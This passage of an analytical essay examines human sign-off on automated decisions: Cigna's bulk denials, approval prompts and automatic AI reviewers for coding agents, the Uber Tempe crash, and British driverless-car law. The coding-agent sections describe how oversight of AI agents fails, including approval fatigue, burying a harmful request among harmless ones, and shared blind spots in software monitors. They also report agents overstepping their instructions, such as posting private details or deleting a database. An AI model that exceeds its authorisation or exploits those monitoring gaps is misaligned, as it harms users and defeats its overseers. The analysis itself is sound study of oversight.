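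The Cigna lawsuit has followed a similar pattern so far, naming two Cigna companies and none of the doctors, though ProPublica published several of their names. Blaming the companies more than the signers seems right in both cases, because the companies chose the workload. Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so managers could see that nobody was reading the cases. Still, a doctor has her own licence and professional duties, and could have refused to sign 60,000 medical decisions a month.

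### How to prove that nobody looked

The simplest evidence is the time spent on each decision. An investigator can divide a signer's working hours by the number of signatures to get an upper limit, without needing the company's own timings. The Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months had fewer than ten seconds for each, even if she did nothing else in a 40-hour week. On the same assumption, Stephan had about a minute for each signature.

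The time a reviewer needs depends on what the signature certifies. Ten seconds is too short to read a medical record. A minute may be enough to compare a balance with a figure on a screen, but it was not enough for Stephan, who swore to much more than the balance. If the law is vague about what a signature certifies, a company can argue that a few seconds were enough.

The rate at which decisions are reversed on appeal is another kind of evidence. ProPublica reported that in 2023 Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna about figures showing that about 80 percent of certain refusals to authorise care in advance were overturned. The figures did not cover PxDx denials, but she suggested that those might follow the same pattern.

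Reversal rates are weak evidence of how many denials were wrong when few people appeal. PBS reports that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them. Cigna expected 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 15,000 of 300,000 patients appealed and 80 percent of them won, we would know that 12,000 denials, or 4 percent of the total, were wrong, but almost nothing about the other 285,000. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the true error rate could be far below 80 percent. But other patients with equally strong cases may have paid a $350 bill to avoid seven months of letters.

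A regulator could get a much better estimate by giving independent doctors a random sample of denials to review in full. That would measure whether the denials were right, but not whether the original reviewer had read anything, since good software can make a lazy reviewer look accurate. To test the reviewer, the regulator could slip in some cases that the software had deliberately marked wrongly and count how many the reviewer caught. Logs of which files the reviewer opened would help too. (Companies that use coding agents face the same problem with programmers who approve the agents' actions.)

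### Making a signature mean review

A statute could start with California's list of what the reviewer must consider and add workload rules like those in the 2012 mortgage settlement. The settlement required servicers to employ enough people, give them reasonable time to verify what they signed, and not pay them by volume in ways that encouraged haste. These rules apply to the managers' choices, which caused most of the problem.

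A minimum time per decision would be easier to enforce than "reasonable time", but a doctor could easily evade it by leaving a file open without reading it. It would still make bulk signing expensive. At five minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors. Cigna would probably have paid many of the smaller claims instead.

The most useful addition might be a rule that a denial is invalid, and the insurer must pay, unless the insurer can show that the named reviewer opened the patient's record. Patients would no longer need to find out what happened inside the company, as the plaintiffs against Cigna have had to do. Insurers would presumably keep better records. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* already advises health plans to "document the human review sitting on top" of each tool, ahead of several state laws that take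 effect in January 2027. Some of the new records would presumably be a formality, so random audits and planted errors would still be needed to find out whether the documented reviews were real.

Legislators also have to decide whether to punish the reviewer. An early version of Arizona's law, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025), had "unprofessional conduct" in its heading, which suggests that doctors might have risked losing their licences. The later text's heading omits those words. The threat of losing a licence would give doctors a strong reason to refuse an impossible workload. It would be fair only if they could refuse without losing their jobs, and if the employer that set the workload faced a larger penalty.

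Some decisions may not need a reviewer. California lets software approve claims without a doctor, so human review grows only with the number of denials. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, automatically block wrongly coded claims but do not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. If legislators let private insurers block wrongly coded claims without a doctor, doctors would sign fewer denials and have more time for each. The insurer would then have to be accountable for the software's error rate, because no doctor would have signed those denials.

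## Coding agents and the arithmetic of human approval

Nobody outside Cigna could watch its doctors sign denials, so investigators had to rely on totals and timings. Coding agents, which are AI agents that write and change software, provide much better evidence about human approval. They can ask the programmer for permission before each step, and the company that makes the agent can count how often people agree, check whether they become less careful as they see more prompts, and insert a dangerous request to test whether they are reading.

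These approval prompts should be a favourable test of per-action accountability, because the programmer chose the task, usually understands the work and sees each action before it happens. The files at risk are also often the programmer's own.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 percent.

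Most requests are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users' response to plans is more telling. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they evidently read them. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off approval prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

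People approve less by hand as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some interruptions had little to do with safety, since people also stopped the agent because it was slow or because they wanted to do the next step themselves.

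Independent researchers Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their care in surveys, so the true figures may be worse. However, 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain more privileges, which suggests that they save their attention for riskier requests.

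Even an attentive person may not be able to tell what an approval prompt means. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any code. Reviewing was the main task of Cigna's medical directors, but an agent's user is also trying to get a job done while supervising it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out.

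### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Automatic review software blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. People usually call this decline approval fatigue, and safety drivers in automated cars lose vigilance in a similar way. But fatigue explains only part of the result. Five out of six people missed the command even when they were fresh, so shorter shifts would not prevent those misses.

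Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it was about to replace most of the prompts with the software. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have cared less than they would about their own code.

People did much better in an independent experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of the seven and approved about 40 percent, even though conditions were close to ideal, with plain-language descriptions and a session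 of only a few minutes. Some of the oversteps were mild enough that people may have welcomed them (most agreed to let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight).

Adding more prompts can therefore make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of requests and then tires. Past some point, sending the reviewer more actions lets more dangerous ones through, because the reviewer has used up their attention on routine requests. This result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not test it on people. The testers' drop from 17 to 5 percent suggests that the assumption is roughly right. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by burying one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google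 DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out, and describes oversight of each action as "already showing strain".

These results also make it harder to blame the person who approved the action. A programmer accused of negligence for approving a disastrous command could point out that 86 percent of professional testers did the same. This defense would not always work, because a court can find a common practice careless. But, as at Cigna, the figure would be a good reason to look at whoever set the workload.

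### Two hundred agents

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each takes 60 consequential actions an hour, such as sending a message or changing a customer's record. That makes 12,000 actions an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, an hour of actions takes 100 hours to review, so the company needs 100 people reviewing at once. If the agents never stop, it needs a staff of 420 working 40 hours a week.

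The company might be able to afford this. It needs one reviewer for every two agents, however many it runs, and the work of an agent that does ten people's jobs could easily be worth more than half a reviewer's salary. But agents keep getting faster and cheaper, while people read at the same speed. If each agent took 600 actions an hour, it would need five reviewers.

A cheaper option is to have one person check a random 1 percent of the actions, or 120 an hour. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents attempt 1.2 harmful actions an hour, and the reviewer sees one about every 83 hours. The agents attempt about 100 harmful actions in that time, so the reviewer misses 99 of them. Random checks are a reasonable way to estimate how often the agents do harm, but finding ten examples would take about five weeks of continuous checking.

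The company could instead use software to choose which actions the person sees. Suppose a filter flags 99 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Each hour it flags 1.19 of the 1.2 harmful actions and about 120 of the 11,999 harmless ones. The person then reviews about 121 actions, which again takes an hour, and roughly one in 100 of them is harmful. Over 83 hours, the filter catches about 99 of the 100 harmful actions, compared with the one that the company would catch without it for the same amount of review.

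This assumes that the person catches everything the filter flags. But about 99 of every 100 flagged actions are false alarms, so the person will get used to clicking "approve". The table shows what would happen over 100 hours, in which the agents attempt 120 harmful actions. The inattentive reviewer in the table catches 13.6 percent, the same share as Anthropic's testers.

| Method of review | Person-hours of review | Harmful actions that go ahead |
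|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers read everything | 10,000 | 0 |
| Inattentive reviewers read everything | 10,000 | 104 |
| A perfect reviewer reads a random 1 percent | 100 | 119 |
| Filter, then a perfect reviewer | 101 | 1 |
| Filter, then an inattentive reviewer | 101 | 104 |
| Filter blocks everything it flags | 0 | 1 |

If the reviewer is inattentive, the filter saves a lot of labour but prevents almost no additional harm, because the reviewer approves most of what it flags. Letting the filter block actions on its own prevents far more harm, but it also blocks about 12,000 harmless actions in the same 100 hours. The reviewer may do better than the table shows, because someone who finds a real problem about once an hour has more reason to stay alert than someone who finds one every 83 hours.

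Anthropic tested a real filter, an early version of its review software, on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the software missed 17 percent. With those error rates, the person would receive about 49 actions an hour, and the filter would miss one harmful action about every five hours. Because 52 cases is a small sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

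Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours. If each agent took 60 actions an hour, together they took about 1.2 million actions. One person spending 30 seconds reviewing each action would need about five years of full-time work. Most of the actions were presumably searching and reading, which nobody needs to approve, but a company could give as many agents the power to send emails or spend money.

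### Checking the finished code

Software companies already have a way to avoid reviewing every step. A second programmer can read a proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. One pull request may result from hundreds of an agent's actions.

Human code review can also fall behind as AI writes more of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and about 90 percent were labeled as AI-written. The number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the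 share that received a human reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved about twice as many without comment. Software reviewed 84 percent of pull requests, up from about 19 percent.

Code quality did not obviously collapse. Programmers had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and fixes did not become noticeably more common in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, including those that make code harder to maintain years later. Much of the earlier human review may also have caught little, or the software may have caught most of what humans would have. This was one company with generous AI budgets, so other companies may see different results.

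Review is rarer still on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing of the rest.

Checking the code at the end also cannot undo what an agent did while writing it. If the agent deleted a customer database during a test, the finished code may still look good.

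### Reviewing only the irreversible and costly actions

Many lawyers and engineers agree with IMDA's working group that humans should authorise only the more significant decisions. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, want the law to require human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. They say review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, authority and time to stop the action.

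Reviewing only irreversible actions looks more feasible. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, 96 of the 200 agents' 12,000 actions an hour would need review, which would take one person 48 minutes. The actual rate is probably higher, because Anthropic's sample included trivial actions and the 12,000 are all supposed to be consequential. If 5 percent were irreversible, the company would need five reviewers at a time. That is still far fewer than 100, and adding a few more would allow them to spend longer than 30 seconds on difficult cases.

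Anthropic also argues that laws requiring humans to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its own figures and the independent studies mostly support this claim.

In December 2025, customers in one region briefly lost access to a tool for tracking what they spend on Amazon's cloud services. The Financial Times blamed AI, while Amazon blamed an employee's error in setting up access controls. Amazon responded by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to production, the live system that customers use. The rule is based on what an engineer could break, and applies whether or not they use AI.

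Amazon's response to four serious incidents on its shopping website in one week of March 2026 is less clear. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site in an internal note. Amazon replied that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one incident had involved such a tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company also told Fortune (2026) that junior engineers do not need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

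The hard part of setting an approval threshold is deciding which actions should fall below it. Suppose the travel firm had required a human to approve any purchase above $5,000. A single order for all 300 tickets, at $120,000, would have needed approval, but the agent could have bought them one at a time for $400 each without it. The firm can fix this by applying the limit to the agent's total spending over a day, but other combinations are harder to foresee. An agent might be allowed to read a confidential file and to post a summary of its work on a public page, and doing both could reveal what the file says. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. Reversible actions can also do damage before anyone reverses them, as when a bad change takes a shop offline for six hours.

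If the company sets a sensible threshold for human approval, a named reviewer can fairly answer for each action above it, because they had time to judge each one. No human has seen the actions below the threshold. Someone still has to answer for where the company set it, and that is more likely to be a manager than the reviewer.

### Approving plans and setting rules

Products such as the coding agent Devin let the user approve a plan instead of every step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If each of the 200 agents submitted a plan for every two hours of work, and each plan took five minutes to read, the company would need about eight reviewers at a time. Reviewers would probably also pay more attention to plans than to individual steps, since Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans. But users may reject plans mostly because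 they prefer a different technical approach, so that rate does not show that reviewers would notice a dangerous plan.

A harmless plan can also lead to a harmful action. In IMDA's hypothetical, Alice would have had no reason to reject a plan to fetch a document and sign her up for a class, because her assistant turned to hacking only when the document was unavailable.

Plans therefore need limits that hold even when the agent changes course. One such limit is a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer from which the agent can reach only certain files and websites. Anthropic reports that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests for approval by 84 percent. If the 200 agents' requests fell by the same proportion, 1,920 an hour would remain, enough to occupy 16 reviewers. A sandbox helps only if someone sets it up correctly, and an agent that has to email customers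 or change a live database can't do its whole job inside one.

Users can also write rules in advance, but in Yan's experiment the participants who did so blocked only about 40 percent of all oversteps, compared with about 60 percent for those who were asked to approve every action. The rules group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Writing the rules may have given them a false sense of security, though the experiment was not designed to find out why they did worse. Yan also recruited some extra participants only for the rules group, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

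The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked both oversteps of that kind without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. A company could have a specialist set such limits for everyone, as financial firms do for automated trading. The person who approves a plan would then answer for the harms that the plan made foreseeable, and the specialist would answer for the limits, even though neither had approved the individual actions.

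### Letting software review

Anthropic made automatic review the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. The software allows most actions, and when it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. A human has to step in only if the agent is blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session. OpenAI offers a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in which a second agent decides whether Codex can act outside its sandbox. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the second agent only makes decisions that a person would otherwise have made.

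OpenAI reports that in a sample of its internal use from March 2026, the second agent approved 99.1 percent of the requests it received, and 99.93 percent of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that about 8 percent of actions reached the second agent. If the same share of all actions were refused, the 200 agents would have about eight refusals an hour, few enough for a person to read them all. However, any harmful actions that were missed would be among the nearly 12,000 an hour that went ahead.

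An approval rate of 99.1 percent is even higher than that of Claude Code's users. But a reviewer's value depends on which actions it refuses, and in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, software did far better than people. Adding the human testers to the software would have helped little, because they caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software let through.

Actual use of Claude Code shows a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen different modes for different work.

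Software is less reliable when an action is dangerous only because the user did not authorise it. Anthropic examined cases from the 17 percent that its software missed. In most of them, the software had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Courts face much the same question when they decide whether a human agent had actual authority.

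It also matters whether a person can overrule the software. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. It flagged all seven oversteps and only three of the eleven actions that the task required, but the participants then approved 46 percent of the oversteps. A company that wants the benefit of a good filter may have to prevent users from overruling it, at least for the worst actions. For example, Anthropic's software is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

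All 200 agents would probably share one software reviewer and its blind spots. A trick that gets past the software once may therefore work on every agent, whereas a hundred human reviewers make different mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's software with artificial examples. Anthropic then strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. These attacks were much more hostile than ordinary use, but a real attacker could be just as hostile and would have more than two weeks.

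Some programmers already answer for an agent's work without reviewing each of its actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who usually has three or four agents working at once and checks on them when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. Under the API Liability Framework, Kai's company could put his name on every call the agents make, although he would have read very few of those calls.

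Kai could fairly answer for giving the agents a suitable task and for noticing obvious trouble. His employer could answer for choosing the review software, deciding what it must block, and occasionally planting dangerous commands to measure how many it misses. The one person-hour of random checking would show whether the software was getting worse, even though it was nearly useless for catching harmful actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems, and an engineer who approves such a change could reasonably be asked to explain why.

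## The safety driver in Tempe and newer rules for driverless vehicles and drones

A programmer supervising a coding agent can usually pause it to think, but someone supervising a self-driving car has to notice a danger and react within seconds. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged the employee behind the wheel but not Uber.

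### The last six seconds

Rafaela Vasquez was the car's safety driver. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take control in an emergency. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it approached Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was traveling at about 44 miles an hour.

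The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system classified her as a vehicle. It then switched her classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

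Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it programmed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking. The driver got no warning during that second. By the end of that second, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's own emergency braking system might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

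Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about five seconds later, after the car had travelled more than 300 feet. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

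The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers among the contributing factors. These findings do not determine legal fault, and federal law bars using NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

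### Why prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had a conflict of interest because it had previously worked with Uber, so it asked Yavapai County to decide on charges. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

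One likely difficulty in prosecuting Uber was that its failings were spread across many people's decisions. Engineers had delayed the braking, managers had cut the number of staff in each car, and supervisors had rarely checked on the drivers. Each could have argued that the safety driver was there to catch mistakes. Vasquez's mistake lasted five seconds and was on video, which made it much easier to describe to a jury.

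Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she faced up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber compensated the family, but only Vasquez was held criminally responsible.

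Her lawyer told the judge that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put her in the car without a second employee. The NTSB's findings partly support this argument. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers usually watched the recordings only after someone reported a possible violation. From April 2017 to February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who broke the ban on using phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss such drivers, but it kept nine and gave them more training. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

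### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash and protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation, by taking the blame when the system fails despite having had little control over it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated Airbus planes, where they mainly monitored the controls, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish observes that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working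 correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails to cope, only the pilot can have malfunctioned.

Vasquez fits this idea only partly. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, another of Elish's examples, made bad decisions because of misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake. But Uber had made her the main protection in an emergency while removing others. Within days, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged.

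Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested whether people generally blame the human more than the machine. In one experiment, 382 people judged fatal crashes of cars that a human and a machine drove together. In some cases, as in Tempe, the machine drove while the human supervised, and neither swerved to avoid a pedestrian. Participants' ratings, which combined blame and causal responsibility, averaged about 70 for the human and 60 for the machine and its manufacturer. When the machine drove without a human supervisor, its rating was about 76. So people blamed the machine less for the same mistake when a human supervisor also failed to correct it.

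The effect was absent when only one of the two made a mistake, and people then blamed a human and a machine about equally. It also disappeared in a version where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Outside driving, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly found that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. These mixed results don't show that juries would consistently blame either the safety driver or the car.

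### Why people stop watching

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. In an experiment published in 1948, he had servicemen watch a pointer move around a dial in small, regular steps and press a key when it made a rare double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 percent in each of the next three, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found that people did not get worse if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, which suggests that an employer can prevent much of the problem by changing the shifts.

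A reliable machine creates a further problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. All the students had the same gauges to watch, but some also had a computer that alerted them to most events and missed a few. On the events the computer missed, students with the computer responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

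Keeping people's eyes on the road may not be enough, either. In a 2018 study led by Trent Victor, then at Volvo Cars, people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automated car did not react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

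Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Nearly all of that experience would have taught a driver that looking away was safe. Better software makes this worse, because a supervisor who has to intervene once an hour gets more practice than one who has to intervene once a year. (Approval fatigue among users of coding agents is a similar decline.)

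### Whether the threat of punishment can keep people alert

Punishment deters people by giving them a reason to choose differently. A driver can choose to leave a phone at home but cannot choose to stay as alert in the third hour of an uneventful drive as in the first five minutes. If a lapse of attention is involuntary, threatening the driver with prison will not prevent it and may only ensure that there is someone to convict afterwards. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises this problem when it asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's situation to respond instantly.

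Defenders of personal liability can reply that much carelessness is voluntary. Prosecutors said Vasquez was watching a television show, not merely daydreaming. A driver who fears prosecution might put the phone away, refuse to work when tired or quit a job that nobody could do safely. If safety drivers could never be liable, a company would also find it harder to recruit drivers who took the work seriously.

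This reply seems right about phones, but choice and incapacity are hard to separate. The NTSB described Vasquez's long distraction as a "typical effect of automation complacency". Bored people look for something to do, and Uber had given its drivers a very boring task. At least 18 drivers also used their phones despite the threat of punishment. Arizona law already prohibited drivers from watching video, Uber could fire anyone who used a phone, and a crash could injure the driver.

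Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Software that monitored the driver's gaze in real time would have made Uber much more likely to catch a distracted driver. The company decided whether to use such software, so a law that makes the company liable is more likely to get it used than one that punishes the driver.

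When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and limited the cars to 25 miles an hour. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. These changes protected people on every trip, while greater attention from Vasquez would have helped only on the trips she supervised. It is hard to say how much liability contributed to the changes, because Uber also faced bad publicity and Arizona's governor had suspended its testing there.

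### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to avoid relying on a human who must watch constantly. Under the Act, a car is driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or the road to intervene immediately. The government can authorise a car that can do this safely and legally. The safety principles used for authorisation must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Uber's test car would not have qualified, and a safety driver in such a car in Britain would still be responsible as a driver.

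Each authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or the developer of its software. This company is responsible for keeping the car up to the required standard and must have the money and competence to do so. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

A car may still signal the user to take over, for example when it is about to leave a motorway. It must give the user enough time to respond and deal safely with a user who does not. If the time runs out, the user becomes responsible for the driving again. The user is therefore a backup, but one who responds to a clear signal and does not have to spot a pedestrian the car has failed to detect.

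The Act and an earlier law on insurance divide responsibility roughly as follows.

| What goes wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | The authorised company, which can face fines, orders to fix the problem or the loss of its authorisation |
| The user ignores a request to take over and the time runs out | The user, for the driving from then on; the company may also face penalties if the car did not respond safely |
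| The user is drunk or has not insured the car | The user |
| A driverless taxi with no user-in-charge breaks down in traffic | The licensed operator that oversees it |
| A self-driving car injures a pedestrian | The car's insurer pays, then can claim the money from whoever was at fault |
| The company hides safety information from the government | The company, which commits a crime; individuals in it can also face prosecution |

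The rule about insurers comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless or find the faulty line of code, though they may receive less if they were partly at fault. After compensating the victim, the insurer can pursue the manufacturer, and it has the money and expertise to do so.

If an authorised car killed someone as Uber's car did, there might be no driver to prosecute. The company could lose its authorisation, but a conviction for corporate manslaughter would require a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part. Some families will want a person to be convicted, and under the Act that often won't happen. But the Act's approach seems better for preventing further deaths, because a software fault can affect every car that runs the software, and the government can order the company to fix all of them at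 once. Convicting the people sitting in the cars would not fix the fault.

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

### From a drone's pilot to a fleet's supervisor

American rules for commercial drones began by making one person directly responsible for each flight. Under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, in force since 2016, that person is the remote pilot in command. The pilot or a visual observer must be able to see the drone, and one pilot cannot fly several at once without a waiver. A company without one would need about 1,000 pilots to keep 1,000 delivery drones in the air. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that the line-of-sight requirement is also a serious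 limitation after disasters, when drones may have to inspect dozens of miles.

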